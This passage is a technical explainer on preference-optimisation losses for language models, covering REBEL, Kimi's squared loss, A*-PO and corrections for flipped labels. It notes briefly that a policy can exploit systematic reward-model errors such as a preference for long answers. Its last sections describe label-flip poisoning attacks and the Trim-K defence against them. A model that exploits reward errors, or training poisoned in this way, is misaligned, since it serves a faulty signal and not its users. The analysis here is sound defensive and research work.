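| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 74.6 |

REBEL trained fastest of the three and was about as accurate as the other two, but it used the most memory because each update has to process two answers together. When Brantley and colleagues moved on to reasoning with up to 16,384 tokens, REBEL ran out of memory, so they had to leave it out.

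The rewards in this experiment were 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so the only possible gaps were −1, 0 and 1. Apart from ties, the gaps therefore gave REBEL no information about preference strength. Its good results on mathematics show that the squared loss works as a reinforcement-learning method, but they are not evidence that graded reward gaps help.

Gao and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single choice, which suits a one-off question better than a conversation. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that REFUEL, a later version for longer dialogues, outperformed both REBEL and DPO in simulated conversations.

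### REBEL assumes the reward gap is correct

REBEL uses the size of the reward gap but doesn't account for how reliable that gap is, because nothing in the loss represents label noise or doubt about the reward model. If a developer averaged the five reward models' gaps, the maritime law pair would get a target of 3.0 and the same push as the clear pair. If the developer had only the model with the widest gap, the target would be 8 and the push 16, more than for either example pair.

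Label noise reaches REBEL through the reward model. If reversed labels shrink the clear pair's measured gap from 3.0 to 1.8, REBEL trains the policy to match 1.8. If a judge's scores vary at random around the correct value, the errors tend to cancel over many similar pairs, because a squared loss is lowest at the average. But the policy learns errors that always go in the same direction, such as a preference for long answers, and can exploit them further in each new round.

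The regret bound doesn't protect against errors in the reward model either, because it measures success by the same reward function. A policy that scores highly under a faulty reward model still satisfies the bound. Later variants such as DRO-REBEL keep the squared loss and add a worst-case objective to guard against such errors.

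## Squared-loss training after REBEL

REBEL compares two answers to each prompt because subtracting one equation from the other removes the unknown constant Z. Developers of reasoning models have since kept the squared loss but replaced the second answer with an estimate of Z. They train largely on problems whose solutions a program can check, so the reward is often 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. With such rewards, the gap that the model learns to match reflects correctness rather than strength of preference.

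### The Kimi loss

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, used a loss of this kind for a reasoning model that it introduced in January 2025. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, start from the same objective as REBEL, with the current policy π_t as the reference. They write τ for the price of the KL penalty, which is REBEL's 1/η. Let ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_t(y)) be the change in an answer's log probability since the round began. The two losses are

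- REBEL: (r(y) − r(y′) − τ[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)])²
- Kimi: (r(y) − b − τℓ(y))²

A baseline b replaces every term that involves the second answer. The exact solution requires b = τ log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the current policy's answers. Du and colleagues sample a group of answers to each prompt and estimate b in one of two ways. The normaliser baseline is τ log Z computed from the group's rewards. The mean baseline is the group's average reward, which is close to τ log Z when τ is large.

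With the mean baseline, a little algebra shows how closely the losses are related. Call r(y) − τℓ(y) an answer's leftover. REBEL penalises differences between leftovers, so its average over all pairs in a group is twice their variance. The Kimi loss penalises each leftover's distance from the average reward, which gives

average Kimi loss = ½ (average REBEL loss) + τ² (average ℓ)².

The last term penalizes lowering the probability of the sampled answers as a group. REBEL has no such penalty, because its loss stays the same if both answers in a pair become less likely by the same factor.

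### What the mean baseline optimises

Moonshot also used the mean baseline for its next large model, Kimi K2. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked out what this loss optimises when τ is too small for the approximation to hold.

Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and τ is 0.1. The mean baseline is then 0.1, while τ log Z is 0.77. With the mean baseline, the target for ℓ is 9 for correct answers, which would require their total probability to rise by a factor of about 8,100. It is already 0.1, so it can rise at most tenfold, and training can only find the best compromise. The table shows the policy that would result from minimizing the loss fully once, along with the implicit gap u between a correct and a wrong answer, whose rewards differ by 1.

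| Accuracy before | After, normaliser baseline | After, mean baseline | u, normaliser | u, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% | 1 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 99.96% | 75% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.7% | 1 | 0.57 |

At small τ, the mean baseline does not match the reward gap, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the exact solution of a different objective, which adds a multiple of the χ² divergence to the KL penalty. The χ² divergence is the average of (π(y)/π_t(y) − 1)² over the current policy's answers. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when an answer's probability rises sharply, and it slows policy changes most where correct answers are rare.

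That caution helps because groups are small. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 16 answers, 85% of groups contain no correct answer. The estimated normaliser is 0 in those groups and 0.72 in a group with one correct answer, while the true value is 0.54. After dividing by τ = 0.1, the difference between the two estimates shifts the target for ℓ by 7.2. The mean baseline moves only from 0 to 0.06, which shifts the target by 0.6.

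Xu and colleagues tested the losses by training two Qwen models on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects for outdated samples per answer instead of per token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
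| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient, new answers for every update | 18.5 | – |
| Squared loss, mean baseline, best τ | 19.6 | 44.0 |

The squared loss clearly beat GRPO on both models but only tied with GSPO on the larger one. On the 7B model, three values of τ gave scores of 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6, so its one-point lead over the policy gradient is weak evidence that it performs better. Its practical advantage was speed, because it made 16 updates from each batch of answers, which cut the total time per token to less than a quarter of the policy gradient's. The normaliser baseline was highly unstable and sometimes collapsed, even with a much larger τ.

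### Token-level training in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot gave up the regression on whole answers for a later model. To see what remains of it, write A for an answer's reward minus the group mean and expand the square in the Kimi loss. Minimising (A − τℓ)² is the same as maximising Aℓ − (τ/2)ℓ², a push in proportion to A and a penalty on the squared change. The objective in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) has both parts, but for each token separately:

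ρA − τ(log ρ)²,

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one.

For small changes, this is highest when each token's log ρ = A/(2τ), whatever the length of the answer. The target change in the whole answer's log probability is therefore about ten times as large for 1,000 tokens as for 100, whereas the earlier loss set one target per answer. Moonshot also switches off the gradient for any token whose log ρ leaves a fixed range, whether the answer was good or bad, and found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. The limit on how far the model moves now depends on this hand-chosen range as well as the reward.

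### A*-PO: one answer per prompt

Both REBEL and the Kimi loss need at least two answers to a prompt in every round. A*-PO, the method that Brantley and colleagues were proposing when they compared REBEL with PPO and GRPO, moves that work to a stage before training:

1. The reference policy writes several answers to each prompt. From their rewards the developer estimates V = β log(average of exp(r/β)).
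2. The policy under training writes one answer per prompt and learns by lowering (β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (r(y) − V))².

V is the optimal value, the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve on the prompt after subtracting the KL penalty. It lies between the average reward and the best reward. With β at 0.5, a problem that the reference solves 10% of the time has a V of 0.25, so the target is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. For a problem that it solves 90% of the time, V is 0.95 and the targets are 0.05 and −0.95. V doesn't change during training because the reference is fixed.

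Brantley and colleagues report that A*-PO achieved competitive accuracy on mathematics while cutting training time by up to half and peak memory by more than 30% compared with PPO, GRPO and REBEL. The memory saving addresses the complaint that REBEL has to process two long answers together.

But how much does the estimate of V matter? If the current policy writes new answers for every update, the average gradient of the loss is

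−2β E[g(y)(r(y) − V − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))],

where g(y) is the gradient of log π(y). Because g(y) averages to zero under the policy, V drops out. What remains is REINFORCE applied to the original reward objective with a fixed reference. In that setting V reduces noise but doesn't change the average direction, and A*-PO inherits any weakness of REINFORCE with a fixed reference.

### How the best answers can disappear

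Huang and colleagues identify one such weakness. They measure a policy by its response coverage, the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best answer, meaning one with the highest reward. Lower coverage is therefore better. It is calculated by averaging 1/π(best answers) over prompts, where π(best answers) is the probability that the policy produces a best answer. If a policy produces a best answer half the time on one prompt and a tenth of the time on another, its coverage is (2 + 10)/2, or 6.

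REINFORCE can worsen coverage while improving average reward. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The exact REINFORCE update then changes the score of answer y in proportion to π(y)(r(y) − J), where π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) is its reward, and J is the average reward. An invented example with J = 0.74 shows how this update can worsen coverage.

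| | Best answer | Good answer | 200 poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probability | 20% | 60% | 20% in total |
| REINFORCE push on the score | 0.052 | 0.096 | −0.0007 each |
| Probability after an exact mirror-descent update, η = 1 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% in total |

The good answer receives nearly twice the push of the best one because the policy generates it more often. Since probabilities add up to one, a small step makes the best answer slightly less likely, even though the average reward rises. The mirror-descent update, which REBEL approximates, multiplies each probability by exp(ηr) before rescaling, so the best answer always becomes more likely because it has the largest multiplier.

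The loss in this example is mild, but Huang and colleagues construct a single-prompt problem where it is severe. Coverage is at most 6 for the starting policy but grows exponentially in 1/√ε before training reaches a policy within ε of the best reward. The best answer then has almost no probability, its gradient nearly vanishes, and training needs exponentially many steps to recover. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. Drawing a few answers from the starting model and keeping the best would have solved the same problem.

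A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to come within ε of the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer's probability has fallen almost to zero.

### Why resetting the reference helps

If the reference moves to the newest policy after every round, the developer can keep the penalty strong. The target in each round is then a nearby policy, which is easier to reach by optimisation, and the small gains accumulate over the rounds. With exact updates, the best answers never become less likely.

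Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for approximate updates. If the errors are small enough in every round, the shortfall from the best reward after T rounds is at most log(2C)/(ηT), where C is the starting model's coverage. For most prompts, the best answers also keep at least half their initial probability.

The conditions are demanding. With C = 6, η = 1, 100 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the shortfall is 0.025, but the typical regression error in each round must stay below about 0.0008, even if no single error exceeds 1.8. The guarantee about best answers then covers at least 63% of prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that developers often take only one to four gradient steps per round, and argue for solving each round more thoroughly.

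They then prove that three squared-loss methods can meet these conditions with a manageable amount of work. The table shows how the bounds grow as the permitted shortfall ε shrinks. It omits the dependence on coverage, logarithmic factors and the size of the model's features.

| Loss | Gradient steps | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi, mean baseline | 1/ε^3.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
| Kimi, normaliser baseline | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
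| REBEL, both answers from the current policy | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

The mean baseline needs smaller steps to limit its bias. The normaliser baseline needs about 1/ε answers per prompt to estimate Z well, which is consistent with its instability in Xu and colleagues' runs with 16 answers per prompt. REBEL has neither requirement because its paired loss has no baseline to estimate. These results are upper bounds on the work required, so they don't prove that REBEL is faster in practice.

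The proofs also assume a much simpler model than a real language model. The policy is softmax-linear, meaning an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. The reward must be bounded and exactly equal to a weighted sum of the same features. The theory treats a whole answer as one choice and leaves out tasks with several rounds of interaction. It gives a good reason to reset the reference, but experiments are needed to show whether coverage collapses in a typical training run.

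### Learning from reward gaps on new answers

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind MMPO) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a fixed reference. It studies DPO with new answers from the current policy in each round, and proves that, with large enough batches, every round brings the policy closer to its target and makes the next batch more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the worst case for a method restricted to comparisons from the starting model. At an error of 0.01, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

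This doesn't contradict the collapse theorem, because Kim and colleagues assume that each round finds the minimum of its loss, while Huang and colleagues count the gradient steps needed to reach it. The faster result requires a batch size that can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the target.

Kim and colleagues also analyse reward distillation, their term for methods that learn from differences in reward, including REBEL. They prove faster convergence rates than for DPO when the rewards are correct and contain no noise, because the learner avoids the randomness of preference labels. For the close pair, an estimate of the 0.4 gap from 100 yes-or-no labels would typically be off by about 0.2, whereas a correct reward model gives the gap directly. In their experiments, on-policy DPO and on-policy distillation outperformed the versions that used older answers,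 and improved steadily from round to round.

### Matching a gap when the reward is 0 or 1

A checker removes the noise of human labels, but it also removes most of the information about preference strength, because a proof with one small error gets the same score as a nonsensical one. In the clear pair, one answer is correct and the other is badly wrong, so the gap of 3.0 becomes 1. In the close pair, both answers are correct, so the gap of 0.4 becomes 0.

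For a right and a wrong answer, matching the gap now means changing the log-odds between them by 1/τ in each round. The developer chooses this amount, which doesn't measure how much better the right answer is. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles every gap, just as halving τ would. Xu and colleagues used −1 and 1, with τ as low as 0.005 for the 7B model, so the literal target was a change of 400 in the log-odds. Sixteen updates are unlikely to get close to that, so the squared loss mainly pushes the log-odds steadily toward the right answer, as in REBEL's Llama-3 experiment.

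Pairs with a gap of zero still matter, because matching their gaps helps preserve a variety of correct solutions. If a policy writes one correct solution 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, an exact fit keeps the odds between them at 3 to 1. In a simple policy with one score per answer, REINFORCE raises the more common solution's score three times as much, so the odds shift further toward it even though the checker rates both equally.

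Difficulty varies from problem to problem. If a policy's accuracy on a problem is p, two independent answers differ in reward with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 2% when p is 1% and 50% when p is 50%. REBEL therefore learns little from very hard or very easy problems. With a mean baseline, a correct answer's reward minus the baseline is 0.9 if the policy solves the problem 10% of the time and 0.1 if it solves it 90% of the time. The reward gap between right and wrong answers is 1 on both problems, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly on the harder one because correct answers are rarer there.

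Developers can build other priorities into a checker's reward. To shorten its models' answers, Moonshot scored correct answers 0 if they exceeded a length budget. It did this in alternating phases of training, and only on problems that the model already solved often enough. In those cases, the gap between a short correct answer and a long one was 1 instead of 0. *Kimi K2.5* reports that this cut output length by 25 to 30% in a test on Kimi K2 Thinking, with almost no effect on performance. For tasks such as outlining an object in an image, Moonshot used the overlap with the correct outline as the reward. An overlap of 0.8 then beats one of 0.5 by 0.3. The size of the gap is informative again, but it measures accuracy, not strength of preference.

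## Correcting for flipped labels

Labelers sometimes misread a prompt, lose concentration or click the wrong button, and the data set then records the worse answer as the chosen one. Conservative DPO and robust DPO both take an assumed flip rate as an extra input and use it to correct the logistic loss for these errors. They change the loss in opposite directions, and only conservative DPO has a target gap.

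### The random-flip model

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that random errors reverse records with the same probability ε, below one half, for every pair. If a share p of people prefer the first answer, the share of records in its favour is

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips therefore multiply the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 when ε is 0.1 and 0.2 when ε is 0.4.

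| | No flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, share of records | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Clear pair, apparent gap | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.37 |
| Close pair, share of records | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Close pair, apparent gap | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

If every pair had many labels, plain DPO would still learn the right order, but with gaps that are too small. With one label per pair, it pushes each flipped pair towards an infinite gap in the wrong direction.

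### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the flip model. The policy gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(u), so the probability of seeing that record, allowing for flips, is (1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u). The natural loss is the flip likelihood,

−log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)].

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so this loss is at most

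−(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u).

Conservative DPO minimises this upper limit. Its slope in u is σ(u) − (1 − ε), so the loss is smallest at

u = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The loss is MMPO's cross-entropy with the same soft label, 1 − ε, for every pair, so the target is 2.2 when ε is 0.1 and 0.41 when ε is 0.4. A target of 2.2 is too low for the clear pair and more than five times too high for the close one.

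The finite target limits the damage from a flipped record, because training stops widening the gap in the wrong direction at −2.2. But conservative DPO in effect applies the noise a second time instead of undoing it. If many people label the clear pair and ε is 0.1, the better answer is preferred in 86% of the records. Softening each label by another 10% lowers the average to 79%, and the learned gap falls to 1.3.

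### Robust DPO

Robust DPO aims to give the same loss, on average, as plain DPO would give on labels without flips. Write L(u) = −log σ(u) for the DPO loss, and suppose that the corrected loss for a recorded label is aL(u) + bL(−u). When the record is right, which happens with probability 1 − ε, the loss is exactly that. When the record is flipped, u changes sign and the loss is aL(−u) + bL(u). For the average to equal L(u), we need

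(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and (1 − ε)b + εa = 0.

The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which gives the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues propose:

[(1 − ε)L(u) − εL(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

Collecting the terms in the average confirms this. The coefficient of L(−u) is −ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε), which is zero. The coefficient of L(u) is ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1 because the numerator equals 1 − 2ε. The loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean DPO loss at every value of u.

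Since L(−u) = L(u) + u, we can write both corrections in a simpler form:

- conservative DPO: L(u) + εu
- robust DPO: L(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε)

The conservative and robust DPO losses each add a term linear in u to the plain DPO loss. This term penalises wide gaps in conservative DPO and rewards them in robust DPO. The gradient widens the gap with weight σ(−u) in plain DPO, σ(−u) − ε in conservative DPO and σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε) in robust DPO. The table lists these weights for ε = 0.1, along with those for the flip likelihood.

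| Loss | Gap −6.0 | Gap −3.0 | Gap 0 | Gap 2.2 | Gap 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPO | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.13 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

At a gap of 2.2, conservative DPO has reached its target, while robust DPO pushes more than twice as hard as plain DPO. Robust DPO corrects for noise without setting a target gap. Its push never falls below 0.125, so its loss on a single pair falls without limit as the gap grows. Plain DPO's loss also keeps falling as the gap grows, but it never drops below zero, and the push fades.

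### Why it is right on average

The extra push makes up for the flipped records, which push the other way. If one of ten similar pairs at a gap of zero is flipped, robust DPO gives nine pushes of 0.625 in the right direction and one in the wrong direction, for a net push of 5.0. Plain DPO would give the same net push if all ten labels were correct. With one flipped, plain DPO gives 4.0 and conservative DPO gives 3.2.

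The cancellation also recovers the right gap if each pair has many labels. The average robust loss is then lowest where

σ(u) = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is the true probability p. For the clear pair, a recorded share of 0.86 becomes 0.95 again, and the learned gap is 3.0.

With few labels, the same formula can give impossible probabilities. With a single label, the recorded share for the chosen answer is 1, and the formula turns this into a probability of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which no finite gap can produce. Even with ten labels on the clear pair, nine or ten of them will favour the better answer about 59% of the time, which makes the corrected probability 1 or more.

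A language model that can fit each pair separately would therefore widen the gap between the recorded winner and loser without limit in every pair, including flipped pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO pushes flipped pairs in the wrong direction more aggressively than the other losses, and they rely on correctly labeled pairs outnumbering flipped ones. That helps only if what the network learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs.

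The correction also makes the loss noisier. At a gap of 3.0, the clean loss for one record is 0.05, but random flips give the robust loss a standard deviation of about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 7.3 when ε is 0.4. These are 1.25 and 5 times the standard deviations for plain DPO.

The missing lower limit comes from the logistic loss and not from the correction itself. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction works for other losses, including IPO's squared loss. Applying it to (u − ½)² gives, apart from a constant,

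u² − u/(1 − 2ε),

which is smallest at u = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). The target rises from 0.5 to 0.625 when ε is 0.1 and to 2.5 when ε is 0.4, but it stays finite. They did not test this version.

### What the error bound guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the optimal policy's by an amount at most proportional to

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

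Here n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of weights in the policy. κ is small when the starting policy's answers vary enough to be informative about other policies. γ is the slope of the logistic function at the widest gap the policy can produce.

Flipped labels multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when ε is 0.1 and 5 when ε is 0.4. Because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the developer needs 1.25² or 5² times as much data to compensate. A guarantee that takes 10,000 clean comparisons would take about 15,600 with 10% of the labels flipped and 250,000 with 40%.

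The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The developer knows ε, and it is the same for every pair.
- The policy is log-linear, which is another name for softmax-linear. For a language model, this corresponds to training only the last layer.
- The weights and features are bounded, so no gap can grow without limit.
- The starting policy's answers vary in every direction that the features can describe.

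The third assumption rules out the runaway gaps by definition, but the bound still worsens quickly as the widest allowed gap grows. Raising that gap from 3.0 to 6.0 lowers γ from 0.045 to 0.0025, which makes the bound 18 times as large. For neural networks, the theorem also has an error term that more data does not remove.

### Film reviews and dialogues

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on film reviews. GPT2-Large continued the openings of reviews from IMDb, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, and trained on 10,000 of these pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The table gives the average reward of each model's reviews.

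| Training step | DPO, clean labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO did as well with 40% of the labels flipped as plain DPO did with none flipped. The corrections were also used to train reward models for PPO. The final rewards were 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss.

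The film-review task favours a method that pushes hard, because the only aim is positive sentiment and the tables don't show how far each policy moved from its starting point. With ε at 0.4, conservative DPO's target is only 0.41, so it may have scored low partly because its policy moved too little. A smaller β might have helped. Robust DPO's push at that flip rate is 2.5 at a gap of zero and 2.0 at a gap of 6.0. Because the push is similar for nearly all records, opposite labels on similar pairs almost cancel.

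The second test used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues with their original labels, whose flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO, and 0.1 gave the best results. The table shows how much each method improved the win rate against the data set's chosen answers, in per cent, compared with the starting model.

| Model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
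|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Robust DPO scores highest on both models, which is some evidence that the correction helps with natural noise. But ε was tuned for robust DPO on part of the test set and then reused for conservative DPO, and the table has no margins of error.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Annotators are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when both answers are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip rate. (This is a different team from the one that analysed the Kimi loss.) Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), returns to the flip likelihood:

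−log[(1 − ε_i)σ(u) + ε_i σ(−u)],

where ε_i is the flip rate for pair i. Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected this loss because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. That objection concerns the value of the loss, not the location of its minimum. With many labels and the right flip rate, the loss is lowest where the predicted share of records matches the actual share, which again means σ(u) = p.

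The flip likelihood also behaves better on a single pair. Its loss cannot fall below −log(1 − ε_i), and its push fades when the policy strongly favours the answer recorded as rejected. At a gap of −6.0 with a flip rate of 0.1, plain DPO pushes with a strength of 0.998 and the flip likelihood with 0.02, because a flipped record is the more plausible explanation for the mismatch. If ε_i is 0.5, the pair has no effect, and if ε_i is higher, training pushes towards the answer recorded as rejected.

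#### Learning the flip rates

A logistic regression predicts ε_i from the answers' lengths, their log probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. For each, Xu and colleagues use the average of the two answers' values and the absolute difference between them, so the prediction doesn't depend on which answer is marked as chosen. Training alternates between the flip model and the policy. It starts with a warm-up for the flip model, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels.

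FA-DPO provably has the same best policy on flipped data as on clean data if the flip rates are accurate. Gradient descent also provably finds the right flip model quickly if the policy's preference probabilities are accurate. But the method has to learn both the flip rates and the preference probabilities, so each theorem assumes that the other half of the method has already succeeded. The method can distinguish flips from weak preferences only by using the features, because both can produce the same choice rate.

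#### Results with simulated flips

To test the method, Xu and colleagues removed pairs with close scores from UltraFeedback. They then built a random logistic model of the same features and flipped the label of every pair with a modeled flip probability of at least 0.8. The table shows results for Pythia-1B. Accuracy is the percentage of clean test pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly, and the win rate is against the model before preference training.

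| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Win rate, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 69.8 |

When 40% of the labels are flipped in a pattern rather than at random, robust DPO's accuracy drops below chance, while FA-DPO's barely falls. Because the flips follow a pattern, they don't cancel out, and robust DPO amplifies them.

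The methods differ less in win rate. FA-DPO leads conservative DPO by 0.9 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 2.7 points with 40% flipped, and chance alone moves a win rate on 1,000 prompts by about 1.5 points. The larger models give stronger evidence. With 40% flipped, Llama-3.1-8B won 68.5% of comparisons after FA-DPO and 56.1% after either plain or conservative DPO. Mistral-7B won 59.0% after FA-DPO and 45.0% after SimPO, the next best method.

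The simulation suits FA-DPO, because the flips depended entirely on features of the pair and came from the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO uses. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but real labeling mistakes are probably less predictable. Without added flips, FA-DPO ranked answers more accurately than DPO but had almost the same win rate.

On a set of Anthropic dialogues with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%. This fits the method's circular structure, in which a poor flip model and a poor policy can make each other worse.

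### Trimming against deliberate flips

An attacker who can flip labels would choose the flips that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence for that case. The defender knows that the attacker flipped at most K labels, but not which ones.

The defence relies on how a flipped label changes the gradient of the DPO loss for a log-linear policy. If v is the difference between the two answers' features, the gradient is −βσ(−u)v for a correct record and βσ(u)v for a flipped one. Since σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, a flip changes the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the policy's current weights. The length of that vector is the pair's impact score. The developer can compute it before training, and it is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label.

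Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, because these could do the most harm, and runs plain DPO on the rest. It doesn't try to identify which pairs are flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the highest-scoring ones less weight.

#### The guarantee

Suppose there are N pairs, and let δ be the highest score among the pairs that remain. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any choice of K flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of clean DPO on the full data by at most

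(sum of the K highest scores)/N + Kδ/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first two terms account for the clean information that trimming discards, and the third accounts for flipped labels among the remaining pairs. Dividing by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the trained weights can end up from those of clean DPO, however long training lasts. This step assumes the weights stay within a bounded region.

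The formula doesn't show that trimming helps, because without any defence K flips can change the average gradient by at most the formula's first term. If every score is 1 and K is 30% of the pairs, the limit on this change is 0.30 for plain DPO and 1.03 for Trim-K. A sharper version of the theorem uses the actual effect of trimming on the clean gradient, and it can give Trim-K the lower limit when a few pairs have much higher scores than the rest. Yang and colleagues note that the theorem does not rank the methods.

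#### Results under three kinds of flip

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from SHP, with the labels flipped on 30% of them. The policy was a set of 384 weights on features from a small text-embedding model, and it chose among 100 candidate answers instead of writing text. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that plain DPO learned on clean data, so lower is better. Some versions add a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values.

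| Method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Flips towards a chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO is the best method in the table when the label flips are random, but the worst when someone chooses which labels to flip. Its proof holds only if the flips are independent of the pair's content. When the flips all move the policy in one direction, the method's extra push moves it further that way.

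In the second column, the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and Trim-K had the same divergence when it removed those pairs from clean data.

The attack in the last column selects flips whose combined gradient steers training towards the mirror image of the clean policy. Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did worse than no defence. The penalty lowers plain DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowers it only a little further. Two worst-case methods did slightly better than the penalty and trimming together, at 0.103 and 0.107.

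The defence can make results worse when the attack is small. In tests on 6,000 SHP pairs, flipping 5% of the labels towards a chosen policy produced a divergence of 0.015 with plain DPO and 0.030 with penalised Trim-K. With 30% flipped, the divergence was 0.110 with plain DPO and 0.039 with penalised Trim-K.

For an ordinary language model, the effect of flipping a label changes as the weights change, so scores computed before training can become outdated. Yang and colleagues have tried only small nonlinear policies so far, which their guarantees do not cover.

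### A near-tie is not a mistake

In the close pair, 40% of people sincerely prefer the second answer, and their labels need no correction. If a developer mistakes this disagreement for a flip rate of 0.4, robust DPO turns the choice rate of 0.60 into a probability of 1.0 and drives the gap to infinity. Conservative DPO errs in the other direction, turning 0.60 into 0.52 and shrinking the gap to 0.08.

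A soft label of 0.60 would be right if the data set recorded only the majority's choice, because the label would restore the minority's share. The right correction therefore depends on both how the developer produced the labels and how often annotators disagree.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li use separate noise models for mislabelled pairs and uncertain judgments. They show that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the loss of accuracy depends on the kind and rate of noise, the number of samples and the distribution of the preference data.

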